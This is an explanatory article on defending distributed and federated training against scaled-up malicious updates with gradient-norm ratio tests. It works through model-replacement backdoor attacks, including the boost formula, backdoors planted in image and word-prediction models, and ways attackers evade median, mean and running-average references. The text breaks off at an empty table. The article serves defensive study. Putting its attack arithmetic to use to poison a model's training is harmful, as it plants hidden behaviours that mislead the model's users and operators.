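# Detecting scaled-up malicious updates in distributed training by the ratio of gradient norms

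## What a scaled-up update does to the average

In distributed machine learning, many machines train one model together. Each machine sends an update to a server, which averages the updates and uses the average to change the shared model. A participant can gain more than an equal share of influence by multiplying its update by a large number before sending it. The norm-ratio test divides the size of each update by a reference size, such as the median for that round, and flags any update whose ratio is too high. The arithmetic of averaging determines how large a multiplier an attacker needs and how visible it is.

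### Gradients and multi-step updates

In data-parallel training, every worker (a machine or participant that computes part of the training) holds a copy of the same model and its own portion of the data. In each round, the server sends out the current weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each worker computes a gradient on its data, a vector with one entry per weight that points in the direction in which the error rises fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the typical form of distributed training.

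Federated learning applies the same scheme to data that should stay where it is. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for phones, whose owners would rather not upload their photos and messages. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the devices, and each of these trains on its own data and returns only the result. In the baseline, each device computes one gradient per round. Because phones have slow uplinks, the main method, Federated Averaging, aims to reduce the number of rounds by having each device take many training steps before it reports. For example, a device with 100 examples that goes through them five times in batches of 20 takes 25 steps.

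An update is either a single gradient or the change in weights after several local steps. After one local step, the change in weights is just the gradient times a constant. After 25 steps, it is the sum of 25 small moves, each starting where the last one ended. This sum is large if the moves point in similar directions and small if they mostly cancel out. The size of a multi-step update therefore depends on the local learning rate, the number of steps and the data.

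Open participation has since spread to language models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) by peers who could join and leave freely and sent compressed multi-step updates over ordinary internet links. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days. Where anyone may join, the operator must account for participants who send updates that don't come from honest training.

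### Averaging and dilution

Let w be the current weights, n the number of updates in the round, and u₁ to uₙ the updates, written as changes in weights. Plain averaging gives the new model

w′ = w + (η/n)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where η is the server learning rate, a number that sets how far the server moves along the average. With η = 1 the server takes the average as it stands.

The norm of an update u, written ‖u‖, is its Euclidean length, or the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5. If a worker multiplies every entry by 100, the direction stays the same and the norm becomes 500.

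Suppose an attacker controls one worker and wants to replace the shared model w with another model x. The worker trains x and sends the difference x − w, as an honest worker would. The server divides that difference by n, so in a round of 100 updates it moves the shared model one hundredth of the way towards x, while the other 99 updates move it according to the honest workers' data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used this unscaled attack as its baseline. Averaging cancelled most of the malicious contribution and the shared model soon lost the rest, so the attacker had to be selected many times and still made slow progress.

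The attacker can offset the dilution from averaging by scaling up its update. If it sends β(x − w), where β is the boost factor, the server moves the model a fraction βη/n of the way to x. With η = 1 and β = n, the server moves the model all the way to x.

The same principle applies to weighted averages, but with a different factor. Many systems weight each worker by its number of training examples. A worker with weight α then needs a boost of 1/α, as Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) worked out independently in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. A worker that holds a tenth of the data needs a factor of 10, however many others take part. If the weights depend on figures that workers report about themselves, a worker can also gain influence by reporting false ones. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection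 in UAV Networks* (2026), a study of drones that jointly train a detector of forged GPS signals, describes an attack that combines a modest boost with an inflated accuracy report. The false report raises the attacker's weight without changing the norm of its update, so a check on norms alone will miss that part of the attack.

### The model-replacement formula

Bagdasaryan and colleagues named the full-strength version of this attack model replacement. Let the attacker send v while the other n − 1 workers send honest updates. The attacker wants the new model to equal x:

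x = w + (η/n)(u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁ + v)

Solving for v gives

v = (n/η)(x − w) − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)

The attacker cannot compute the last term, because it does not see what the others send. Bagdasaryan and colleagues drop it. As the shared model converges, they argue, the honest updates increasingly reflect the peculiarities of each worker's data, point in different directions and nearly cancel when summed. What remains is

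v ≈ (n/η)(x − w)

so β = n/η. If the honest updates do not cancel, the new model is x plus (η/n)(u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁), which means that the attacker misses its target by roughly the step that the honest workers would have caused anyway. Early in training that step is large and can overwrite the attacker's work. Late in training it is small.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, reach the same formula from the slightly different assumption that each honest update is small near convergence, rather than that honest updates cancel in the sum. The difference hardly matters to the attacker, but it matters a good deal for a check that compares norms. A boosted update stands out when honest updates are small, but less so when they only cancel, because each can still be large.

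An attacker who knew the honest updates would need neither assumption. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server combines updates in a weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, a single worker who knows the other updates can set the result to any vector. The proof is the exact equation for v above, with general weights in place of 1/n. No choice of fixed, non-zero weights prevents this, so to protect the result, the server has to examine the updates before combining them.

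The 2018 paper uses n differently from the formula above, to mean the total number of enrolled participants, including those who sit out the round. Its scaling factor is that total divided by a "global learning rate". If we call the total P and the rate g, the server in the paper multiplies the sum of the updates by g/P, while the formula above multiplies it by η/n, so η = gn/P and the scaling factor P/g equals n/η. The factor is about 100 in both of the paper's experiments, for different reasons.

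| | CIFAR-10 images | Reddit word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled participants (P) | 100 | 83,293 |
| Updates per round (n) | 10 | 100 |
| Global learning rate of Bagdasaryan and colleagues (g) | 1 | 800 |
| Server learning rate as defined here (η = gn/P) | 0.1 | about 0.96 |
| Boost factor (β = n/η) | 100 | about 104, which they round to 100 |

Full replacement in the image experiment took a factor of 100, even though each round had only ten updates, because the server moved only a tenth of the way along the average. The attacker's factor equals the number of workers, as is commonly stated, only when η = 1. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) sets η to 1 and states the factor as n/η.

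### The experiments of 2018

In both experiments the attacker tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For the image task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues split the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 unevenly among the 100 participants. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. For the text task, each participant was a Reddit user, and the attacker wanted the word predictor to end a particular sentence with a particular word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

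In the main test, the attacker controlled one participant in one round. Right after that round, the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor was close to 100%, and its accuracy on the ordinary task did not drop. Poisoning the training data without scaling up the update achieved nothing in a single round. The backdoor then faded as honest updates accumulated, at a speed that depended on the backdoor. Even a poor one, with a common trigger sentence, worked for more than 20 further rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors from the very early rounds faded quickly, while those added after round 1,000 tended to last.

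On the word-prediction task, backdoor accuracy reached 100% at a factor of 100. It stayed high at smaller factors, although by the arithmetic above a factor of 50 moves the model only about halfway to x. Larger factors did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. An attacker who does not know n or η can therefore start with a low factor and raise it each round while monitoring the backdoor accuracy. The norm of the submitted update grew with the factor, and the ratio test is meant to detect this growth.

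The norm of a boosted update is β‖x − w‖, so it depends on how far the attacker must move the model to plant its backdoor as well as on the boost factor. With the factor fixed at 80, Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed single words in the Astoria sentence and measured the update each version required. The original sentence required an update with a norm of 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with the rare word "palatable" raised the norm to 89.5, while replacing "is" with the less common "tastes" lowered it to 26.7. The norms differed more than threefold at the same boost factor, so an attacker who is free to choose its backdoor can pick one that produces a smaller norm.

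Several attackers in one round can split the scaling factor between them. If f of them each send β(x − w), the model moves fβη/n of the way from w to x, so each needs only β = n/(fη) for full replacement. They also have a reason to coordinate, because f full-strength updates move the model f times the intended distance. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that when more than one attacker attempted full replacement in a round, there was a very high chance of exploding gradients, which stopped training altogether. The paper therefore divides the factor among the active attackers. The 2018 finding that oversized factors did no damage to a word predictor seems at odds with this result and probably does not hold for models in general.

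These are old experiments on small models, of 2.7 million and 10 million parameters, with no defence at the server. Later authors disagree about how seriously to take the attack. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. *CARVY-FL* (2026) uses a backdoor combined with model replacement as its primary threat model. The drone study uses a factor of only 3, well below what replacement requires. A check tuned to catch factors near n would be of little use against such an attacker.

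### Backdoors and attacks that wreck training

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's performance on its main task or keep training from converging. Much of the work on such attacks uses the word "Byzantine", which in distributed computing describes a machine that may behave in any way, through malice or a fault. For Blanchard and colleagues, a stalled process can count as Byzantine, so an enormous update may not come from an attacker.

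The operator will usually notice an untargeted attack, because accuracy falls. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model still performs well on ordinary inputs and, as Sun and colleagues point out, the defender often does not know which behaviour to look for. The main attraction of inspecting norms is that it requires only the sizes of the updates, not knowledge of the attacker's goal.

Because a norm check ignores the purpose of an update, it can also miss attacks. An attacker who wants to wreck training can flip the sign of every entry in its update, which reverses the direction but leaves the norm unchanged. The check will pass this update, but it can catch random noise added to the weights because the noise increases the norm. Neither result depends on how much harm the update does.

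### The test

For each update i in a round, compute the norm ratio

r_i = ‖u_i‖ / N

and flag the update if r_i > τ. Here N is the reference magnitude, a typical size for an honest update, and τ is the threshold, the largest ratio that the server accepts without action. A full replacement attempt by one worker has

r = (n/η) · ‖x − w‖ / N

With n = 100 and η = 1, an attacker scales up its update by a factor of 100. If the unscaled update is as large as a typical honest one, the ratio is 100. If it is only a twentieth of that size, the ratio is 5, which an honest worker with unusual data might also produce. An attacker who knows the threshold τ can also shrink its update to stay below it. The server must see individual updates to compute the ratio, which it can't do under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum.

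The SignGuard filter, from *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021), applies the test with the median gradient norm of the round as N. It sets a strict upper limit and a looser lower one, because small gradients do less harm. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026), a scheme for hospitals that train together without a central server, computes the ratio separately for each weight matrix, the block of weights belonging to one layer of the network. It divides each matrix's norm by the median norm among a small group of peers, leaving out the update under test, and rejects the update only if enough matrices fall outside the accepted range. A separate test of direction is meant to catch the flipped signs. A rejection lowers a participant's reputation and can lead to a temporary suspension, but never by itself to permanent removal, because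 an honest hospital with unusual patients can also fail the test.

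## Computing the ratio and choosing what to divide by

The server can measure the numerator of the norm ratio exactly, but it has to estimate the reference magnitude N, often from a set of updates that includes the attacker's.

### One round of the check

In an example round with ten updates, nine come from honest workers, one of whom has unusual data, and the tenth comes from an attacker who has scaled it up.

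1. The server sends the current weights to the ten workers and collects their updates.
2. It computes the norm of each update. Suppose the norms are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.6 (the honest worker with unusual data) and 40 (the attacker).
3. It computes N. With the median as reference, N is halfway between the fifth and sixth values in order of size. Both are 1.0, so N = 1.0.
4. It divides each norm by N. Eight ratios lie between 0.6 and 1.2, and the last two are 2.6 and 40.
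5. It compares each ratio with the threshold τ. With τ = 3 it flags only the attacker. With τ = 2 it also flags the honest worker with unusual data.
6. It rejects or shrinks the flagged updates, averages the rest and moves the model.

The norms in this round add up to 50.1, so without the check the attacker's update would make up about 80% of the total norm that goes into the average.

The server should reject any update that contains a non-finite number before it computes anything else. If one entry is "not a number", the norm is too, and in standard floating-point arithmetic the comparison r > τ is then false, so the update would pass. The server should also sum the squares in at least 32-bit precision, because the square of any entry above 256 overflows in the common 16-bit format.

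### What to measure

In some systems, workers return their whole local model instead of the change they made to it, so the server must subtract the shared model before taking the norm. Suppose the shared model has norm 100, an honest update has norm 1, the attacker's update has norm 40, and both updates are at right angles to the shared model. The honest worker's model then has norm √(100² + 1²), or about 100.005, and the attacker's has norm √(100² + 40²), or about 107.7. The ratio between the whole models is about 1.08, while the ratio between the updates is 40. The server must also subtract the version the worker started from. If a slow worker started two rounds ago, subtracting the current model mixes two rounds of other workers' updates into its own.

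If the server weights workers by how much data they hold, an update's effect on the model depends on the weight times the norm. The server could apply the test to that product, which would catch an attacker who inflates its weight by overstating how much data it holds. But an honest worker with ten times the usual amount of data would then have ten times the usual ratio, so verifying the weights separately is probably better.

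The norm of the whole update can hide a large change in a small part of the network. Suppose an honest update has norm 0.995 in its large layers and 0.1 in one small layer, for a total of 1.0. If an attacker multiplies only the small layer's part by 20, its norm rises to 2.0, but the total rises only to √(0.995² + 2.0²), or about 2.2. A threshold of 3 on the whole update misses this, while a check on each layer finds a ratio of 20. Checking each layer requires more tests, which produce more false alarms. If each of 50 tests wrongly flags 1% of honest updates, and the errors are independent, about 40% of honest updates will fail at least one. PoCQ therefore rejects an update only if several weight matrices fail. A check on each layer must also allow for layers that training leaves unchanged, where the median norm is zero and the ratio is undefined.

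The Euclidean norm also responds weakly to a change in only a few entries. An update with a million entries of 0.001 has norm 1.0. Adding 1.5 to one entry raises the norm only to 1.8 but multiplies the largest entry by about 1,500. *TinyGuard* (2026), a defence for devices with little computing power, therefore records three measures of each update's size: the Euclidean norm, the sum of the absolute values and the largest absolute value. The server compares a short list of statistics, including these three, with the median list for the round. It then divides the differences by their typical spread, whereas the ratio test divides by a typical size.

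### Four candidates for the reference

The table shows four references applied to the example round. The first two come from the ten norms. The other two are assumed values, 1.1 for the norm of the server's own gradient on trusted data and 1.3 for the average norm over past rounds, when updates were larger.

| Reference magnitude | N | Ratio of the unusual honest update | Ratio of the attacker's update |
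|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the round | 1.0 | 2.6 | 40 |
| Mean of the round | 5.01 | 0.52 | 8.0 |
| Gradient on trusted data | 1.1 | 2.4 | 36 |
| Running average of past rounds | 1.3 | 2.0 | 31 |

All four references work against one attacker when the threshold is 3. Their results differ when there are more attackers, when the attackers know which reference the server uses, or when honest updates change size.

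### How the mean hides an attacker

The attacker's own norm is part of the mean, so each increase in the numerator also increases the denominator. Let f attackers each send an update of norm A, and let H be the sum of the honest norms. The mean is (H + fA)/n, and the ratio of each attacker is

r = nA / (H + fA) = n / (f + H/A)

As A grows, H/A shrinks towards zero and r approaches n/f without reaching it. If one worker in ten is an attacker, the limit is 10. In the example, the attacker's ratio is 40/5.01, or 8.0. Making the attacker's update a hundred times larger, with norm 4,000, raises its ratio only to 9.97, but lowers a typical honest worker's ratio from 0.2 to 0.0025.

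Statisticians call this effect, in which outliers distort the measure used to detect them, masking. It gets worse with more attackers. The limit on the ratio is 5 with two attackers in ten and 2.5 with four, so a threshold of 3 can never flag four attackers with equal norms, however large their updates are. In general, a test that divides by the mean and uses a threshold τ cannot detect attackers with equal norms once they make up 1/τ of the round.

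Attackers can evade detection even better by sending updates of unequal size, because a larger update raises the mean and can hide a smaller one. Suppose a second attacker replaces the honest worker with norm 1.2 and sends an update of norm 400. The mean rises to 44.9. The server flags the second attacker, whose ratio is 8.9, but the update of norm 40 now has a ratio of only 0.89. If the server divides by the median instead, which stays at 1.0, the two ratios are 400 and 40.

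Leaving the update under test out of the mean helps against a single attacker. In the example, the other nine norms average 1.12, which gives the attacker a ratio of 36. With f attackers of equal norm, however, the other f − 1 still inflate the mean and limit each attacker's ratio to (n − 1)/(f − 1), or 3 for four attackers in ten.

### When the median fails

The median depends on the order of the norms, so an attacker whose norm is already above the median doesn't change it by going from 40 to 4,000. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* justifies SignGuard's use of the median on the ground that it always lies in the honest set. With an honest majority, this is true in the sense that the median lies between the smallest and largest honest norms, though not necessarily near the middle of them.

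Suppose attackers control four of the ten workers, and the six honest norms are 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.6. The median of the honest norms is 1.0. If all four attackers send larger updates than any honest worker, the fifth and sixth values in the full sorted list are 1.2 and 2.6, and the median rises to 1.9. With τ = 3, each attacker can then send an update of norm up to 5.7 instead of 3.0. The attackers can also send tiny updates to pull the median down towards the smallest honest norms, which makes other honest updates look too large.

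The median no longer works as the divisor when five of ten workers are attackers. If the honest norms are 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and each attacker sends an update with norm 40, the median is 20.6, halfway between 1.2 and 40. Each attacker then has a ratio of 1.9 and passes. Every honest worker has a ratio below 0.06, so a check that also sets a lower limit of 0.1, as SignGuard does, would reject all the honest updates and keep all the malicious ones.

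An honest majority among all workers doesn't guarantee one in every round. Xia, Tao and Li (2021), in *ToFi*, give the example of a system with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, in which the server draws 10 at random for each round. The probability of drawing exactly k malicious workers is

C(20, k) · C(80, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing this for k from 5 to 10 gives about 0.025. So about 2.5% of rounds contain five or more attackers, enough to corrupt the median of ten, and within 27 rounds it is more likely than not that at least one such round has occurred. Since Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a single round was enough to plant a backdoor, this is a serious gap. Drawing 20 workers per round narrows it considerably: ten or more of the 20 are then malicious in about one round in 1,500.

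The calculation assumes that the server draws workers at random and that the attacker cannot add more workers. Where anyone may join under several identities, the share of malicious workers may soon rise from 20% to 50%, and no statistic computed from the round alone can then identify the honest half. Xia and his co-authors instead score each worker's model by its error on a small reference dataset held by the server.

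### A gradient computed on trusted data

A server with some clean data of its own can compute what an honest update should look like. The size of that update does not depend on the workers' submissions, so neither masking nor a malicious majority in the round affects it.

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) has the operator collect about 100 clean training examples, called the root dataset. Staff could label some digits by hand for a digit recogniser, for example, and Google's employees typed the text for its phone keyboard. In each round, the server trains the shared model on the root dataset with the same number of steps, learning rate and batch size as the workers to get its own update u₀. It then does two things to each worker's update u_i.

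First it computes a trust score from the direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between u_i and u₀, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Negative values count as zero, so an update that points away from the server's has no influence. Then the server rescales every update to the length of its own:

ū_i = (‖u₀‖ / ‖u_i‖) · u_i

FLTrust averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, to get the new update for the shared model. The rescaling factor is 1/r_i with N = ‖u₀‖, so FLTrust uses the norm ratio without a threshold. If the server's update in the example round has norm 1.0, the attacker's update shrinks by a factor of 40 and the honest update of norm 0.6 grows by two thirds. FLTrust deliberately enlarges small updates to dilute the malicious ones, on the assumption that small updates are more likely to be honest.

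FLTrust's tests included a scaling attack in which 20% of the workers were malicious and the boost factor equalled the number of workers. On the CIFAR-10 images, plain averaging ended with a test error of 90% and the attacker's label on every test picture with the trigger. A model that gave the attacker's label to every picture would score exactly this, so the attack probably destroyed the model rather than hiding a backdoor in it. That would not be surprising, because the 20 attackers each used a factor of 100 when 5 would have been enough under η = 1. With FLTrust, the error was 18% and the backdoor worked on 2% of the pictures with the trigger. It worked on at most 3% in any of the six datasets.

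Cao and colleagues compared variants of their method on handwritten digits. When they kept the trust scores but left out the rescaling, the scaling attack raised the test error to 94%, against 5% for the full method. A version that shrank large updates but left small ones alone had an error of 6%. Removing the cut-off at zero while keeping the rescaling also gave 94%, so controlling the size of the updates was necessary here but not sufficient.

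A trusted reference depends on the quality of the data used to compute it. The FLTrust experiments tested this by increasing the share of the root dataset drawn from a single class. On CIFAR-10, each class would make up 10% of an unbiased sample. With 40% from one class, the method still worked reasonably well, with an error of 27% under the strongest attack. At 60%, the error was 21% without an attack and as high as 68% with one, and at 80% the model learned nothing even without an attack. The scaling attack did little extra harm at 60%, leaving an error of 22% and a backdoor rate of 4%. The untargeted attacks caused the larger errors, which suggests that biased root data distort the direction of the server's reference update well before they distort its size.

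### Distance from the trusted gradient

An earlier method by a different Cao combines size and direction in one test. Cao and Lai (2019), in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, accept a worker's gradient g_i only if

‖g_i − g₀‖ ≤ ξ ‖g₀‖

where g₀ is the server's gradient on clean data and ξ is a constant. The server averages the accepted gradients together with its own. A small ξ limits the harm that an accepted attacker can do but turns away more honest workers.

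This rule includes a norm-ratio test, because by the triangle inequality any accepted gradient has a norm between (1 − ξ) and (1 + ξ) times ‖g₀‖. It must also lie within an angle of arcsin ξ of the server's gradient. In the paper's simulation, the clean set had 1,000 samples and ξ was 1.5 · 1,000^(−1/4), or 0.2667, so accepted gradients have norm ratios between 0.73 and 1.27 and an angle of at most about 15 degrees. If the server's gradient in the example round has norm 1.0, the rule rejects the updates of norm 0.6, 2.6 and 40 on size alone. The other seven must also point in nearly the same direction as the server's gradient. A gradient with its sign flipped fails by a wide margin because it is about 2‖g₀‖ away from g₀.

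The simulation had 100 workers fitting a linear model with 20 parameters. When 90 of them sent reversed gradients, training still converged, and it did so faster than when the server used only its own data. In a run with 60 attackers, training with the rule took 140 rounds to reach an error that the server alone took 300 rounds to reach. Cao and Lai prove convergence for any number of attackers, but their guarantee is no better than what the server could achieve with its clean data alone, because in the worst case every worker is malicious.

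Such a narrow limit suits their setting, where each worker computes its gradient on all its data, the workers have similar data and the model is simple. Honest gradients differ more when neural networks are trained on small batches. The SignGuard paper cites measurements in which the standard deviation of a gradient entry across honest workers was larger than its mean. If that holds for most entries, two honest gradients are typically more than 60 degrees apart, and a limit of 15 degrees would reject nearly all honest gradients.

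A related problem arises late in training, even with simple models. Close to the optimum, the true gradient is almost zero, and both g_i and g₀ consist mostly of sampling noise. Two independent noise vectors of length s in many dimensions lie about 1.4s apart, far more than 0.27s, so the rule would also reject honest workers' gradients. Cao and Lai's proof that honest gradients pass with high probability, given enough clean data, does not seem to account for this case. The consequence is mild because the server then continues with its own gradient, but it loses the benefit of the workers' gradients. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) notes that the server's gradient roughly follows the global one when training is far from convergence, and recommends combining a loose filter on direction with a robust averaging method.

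If a test uses only norms, the server should compute its gradient the same way the workers do. The noise in a gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of examples it is averaged over. If workers use batches of 32 and the server computes its gradient on 1,000 examples, the server's noise is about 5.6 times smaller. Near convergence, where noise makes up most of the gradient, honest workers would have ratios of about 5.6. FLTrust avoids this by using the workers' batch size on the server.

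The theoretical guarantees for trusted references are weak for large models. FLTrust's error bound assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and identically distributed data, and it grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to clean examples. With millions of parameters and 100 clean examples, the bound is too loose to guarantee much, although FLTrust performed well in experiments. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, describe the growth of error with the number of parameters as a weakness of most existing robust methods.

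### A running average of past rounds

A server without clean data can also look backwards. Let m_t be a typical norm in round t, such as the median. An exponential running average updates the reference after each round by

N_{t+1} = ρN_t + (1 − ρ)m_t

where ρ, a number just below 1, sets how slowly old rounds fade. With ρ = 0.9, half the effect of a round is gone after about seven more rounds.

Such a reference can still work in a round where most updates are malicious. In the example with five attackers in ten, the round's own median was 20.6. If the reference from earlier rounds is still 1.0, each attacker has a ratio of 40 and is rejected. The server must test the round's updates against the old N before updating it, and must leave the rejected updates out of m_t. Otherwise the corrupted median would raise the next reference to 0.9 · 1.0 + 0.1 · 20.6, or about 3.0, and roughly triple the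 norm an attacker could send without being rejected.

Even with that precaution, patient attackers can push the reference upwards by staying just under the threshold. Suppose honest norms average 1.0, the server takes m_t as the mean of the accepted norms, and a fraction q of the workers always sends the largest update allowed, with norm τN. The reference then settles where N = (1 − q) + qτN, which gives

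N = (1 − q) / (1 − qτ)

With τ = 3, N settles at 1.29 if one worker in ten is an attacker, at 2.0 if two are, and at 7 if three are. With four, it grows without limit, as it does whenever attackers make up a fraction 1/τ or more of the round. Dividing by the mean of a single round also stops detecting attackers at that fraction. Using the median for m_t prevents unlimited growth as long as honest workers are the majority.

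Running averages also lag behind real changes, while a median taken within the round adapts at once. If the operator doubles the workers' learning rate, honest updates may roughly double in size, which would put every honest ratio close to 2 for the next few rounds. When honest updates shrink quickly, as they often do early in training, the reference stays too high and attackers can scale up their updates further without being detected.

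The server should divide by the average of past gradients' norms rather than the norm of their average. The SignGuard paper suggests using the previous round's combined gradient as a stand-in for a correct one when comparing directions. Its norm would be misleading for comparing sizes, because averaging cancels much of the noise in individual gradients. If 50 gradients of norm 1.0 are mostly independent noise, their average has a norm of about 1/√50, or 0.14, so an ordinary honest update would have a ratio of about 7.

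A reference can also depend on the round number instead of the data. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the Balance method, in which each participant in round t accepts a neighbour's model only if it lies within a distance γ₀αᵗ of its own, with α between 0 and 1. Attackers cannot change this limit because it shrinks by a fixed factor every round. But if the distances between honest models shrink more slowly than the limit, honest participants will eventually reject each other's models.

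### SignGuard and the evidence for the median

In each round, SignGuard's server computes the median gradient norm M and keeps the gradients whose norm is between 0.1 and 3.0 times M. Separately, it picks a random 10% of the entries, the same ones for every gradient, and computes the fractions that are positive, negative and zero. A clustering algorithm groups gradients with similar fractions, and the server keeps the largest group. For the gradients that pass both filters, the server scales any norm above M down to M, then averages them. In the example round, the attacker's update fails the norm filter. The honest update of norm 2.6 passes it and, if it also passes the sign filter, enters the average with norm 1.0.

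The second filter is for attacks that produce gradients with ordinary norms. In the Little Is Enough attack, malicious workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each entry across honest gradients and send the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. The result resembles an honest gradient in its size and its distance from other gradients, but many of its entries change sign.

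The main experiments spread the training data evenly across 50 workers, ten of them malicious. The table gives the best test accuracy of a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10 and, where the paper reports them, the average shares of honest and malicious gradients that SignGuard kept. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 93.16% and SignGuard 93.03%.

| Attack | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, SignGuard | Honest gradients kept | Malicious gradients kept |
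|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.53% | 92.78% | – | – |
| Sign-flipping | 79.63% | 88.61% | 68.7% | 39.1% |
| Little Is Enough | 55.86% | 92.93% | 95.3% | 0% |
| ByzMean | 17.18% | 92.46% | 96.3% | 0% |
| Min-Max | 23.84% | 92.56% | 96.5% | 0% |
| Min-Sum | 18.17% | 92.47% | 96.4% | 0% |

In the random attack, malicious workers send pure noise. Min-Max and Min-Sum push a malicious gradient as far from the honest average as they can while keeping it within the spread of the honest gradients. SignGuard lost 3% to 5% of honest gradients against most of these attacks, although evenly spread data make that easier. It did worst against sign-flipping, because ResNet-18 gradients have about as many positive entries as negative ones, so reversing the signs hardly changes the fraction of each. A variant that also compares directions cut the malicious share under sign-flipping to 9.8% and raised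 accuracy to 92.48%, but it kept less than 80% of honest gradients under every attack for which that figure is reported.

None of the attacks in the main comparison simply multiplies a gradient, so these results do not isolate the effect of the norm filter. The closest is ByzMean, in which half of the malicious workers send a chosen vector, here the one from Little Is Enough, and the other half send whatever makes the overall mean equal to that vector. With 50 workers and the paper's settings, the second half must send the honest mean minus 2.7 standard deviations in each entry. If noise dominates the gradients, the second half's vector is at most about 2.7 times as long as an honest one, just under the limit of 3.0. The sign filter therefore probably accounts for the result against ByzMean.

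A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 removed parts of the direction-comparing variant one at a time. It included a scaled attack, in which malicious workers reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 100 when the defence had no control on norms, and otherwise by 3, to match the upper limit.

| Defence in use | Accuracy, random attack | Accuracy, scaled reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Norm filter only | 47.41% | 44.48% |
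| Clustering only | 88.43% | 25.29% |
| Clipping only | 55.27% | 54.29% |
| Norm filter and clustering | 93.17% | 92.43% |
| Clustering and clipping | 93.11% | 93.02% |
| All three | 92.76% | 93.16% |

Clustering on its own failed against reversed gradients multiplied by 100. Adding the norm filter brought accuracy to 92.43%, but that was against a different attack, with a multiplier of only 3. The experiment therefore measures what an attacker can still do after lowering its multiplier to pass the filter. The norm filter by itself did not stop that attacker from ruining the model. Clipping worked about as well as the filter when combined with clustering. The paper acknowledges that the two may seem redundant, but keeps the filter because it adds almost no overhead and quickly removes gradients that are far too large.

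The norm filter did surprisingly badly against random noise: accuracy with the filter alone was 47.41%, hardly better than with no defence. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per entry, the paper's standard setting, has a norm of about 0.5 times the square root of the number of entries. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so the norm would exceed 1,600. The filter should have removed every such gradient unless honest gradients had norms above 500, which would be unusually large. Perhaps the attackers in this experiment scaled their noise to fit the limit, as they did with the reversed gradients, but the paper does not mention it.

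## Setting the threshold

In the example round, a threshold of 3 flags only the attacker, as would any threshold from 2.6 to just under 40. The choice is harder when attackers know the threshold, or when honest participants' ratios are more spread out than in the example.

### The costs of a high and a low threshold

An update that passes the check has a norm of at most τN. If f attackers all send updates of that size in the same direction, their sum has norm fτN, and plain averaging with η = 1 divides it by n. Compared with sending nothing, they can shift the average by up to

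fτN / n

With n = 50, f = 10 and τ = 3, the shift is 0.6N. The 40 honest workers, with updates of norm N, contribute at most 0.8N, and only if all their updates point the same way. If the honest updates are mostly independent noise, they contribute about √40 · N/50, or 0.13N, less than a quarter of what the attackers can add.

A low threshold flags honest workers, and how many depends on how much honest ratios vary. As an illustration, suppose the logarithms of the honest ratios follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A typical ratio is then 1, and ratios above 2 are as common as ratios below one half. The false alarm rate, the share of honest updates that the check flags, is

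P(r > τ) = 1 − Φ(ln τ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table shows this rate for three values of σ, then the threshold that would flag exactly 1% of honest updates and the shift that ten attackers in 50 could cause at that threshold.

| σ | Honest updates flagged at τ = 3 | Workers flagged in a round of 50 | τ that flags 1% | Largest shift at that τ |
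|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.013% | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.4N |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.6N |
| 0.8 | 8.5% | 4.2 | 6.4 | 1.3N |

When honest updates vary widely in size, the operator has to accept frequent false alarms or a large possible shift.

*PVBRF-ID* (2026) describes a network intrusion detector that the sites of an oilfield company train jointly, and reports how much a tight norm bound reduces its accuracy. The table gives the results for four values of κ, the factor that sets the norm bound. "Typical" sites are the third whose traffic mix is closest to the server's reference data, and "atypical" sites are the third farthest from it. F1 is an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed intrusions and false alerts.

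| κ | Honest updates rejected | Typical sites accepted | Atypical sites accepted | F1, no attack | F1, sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
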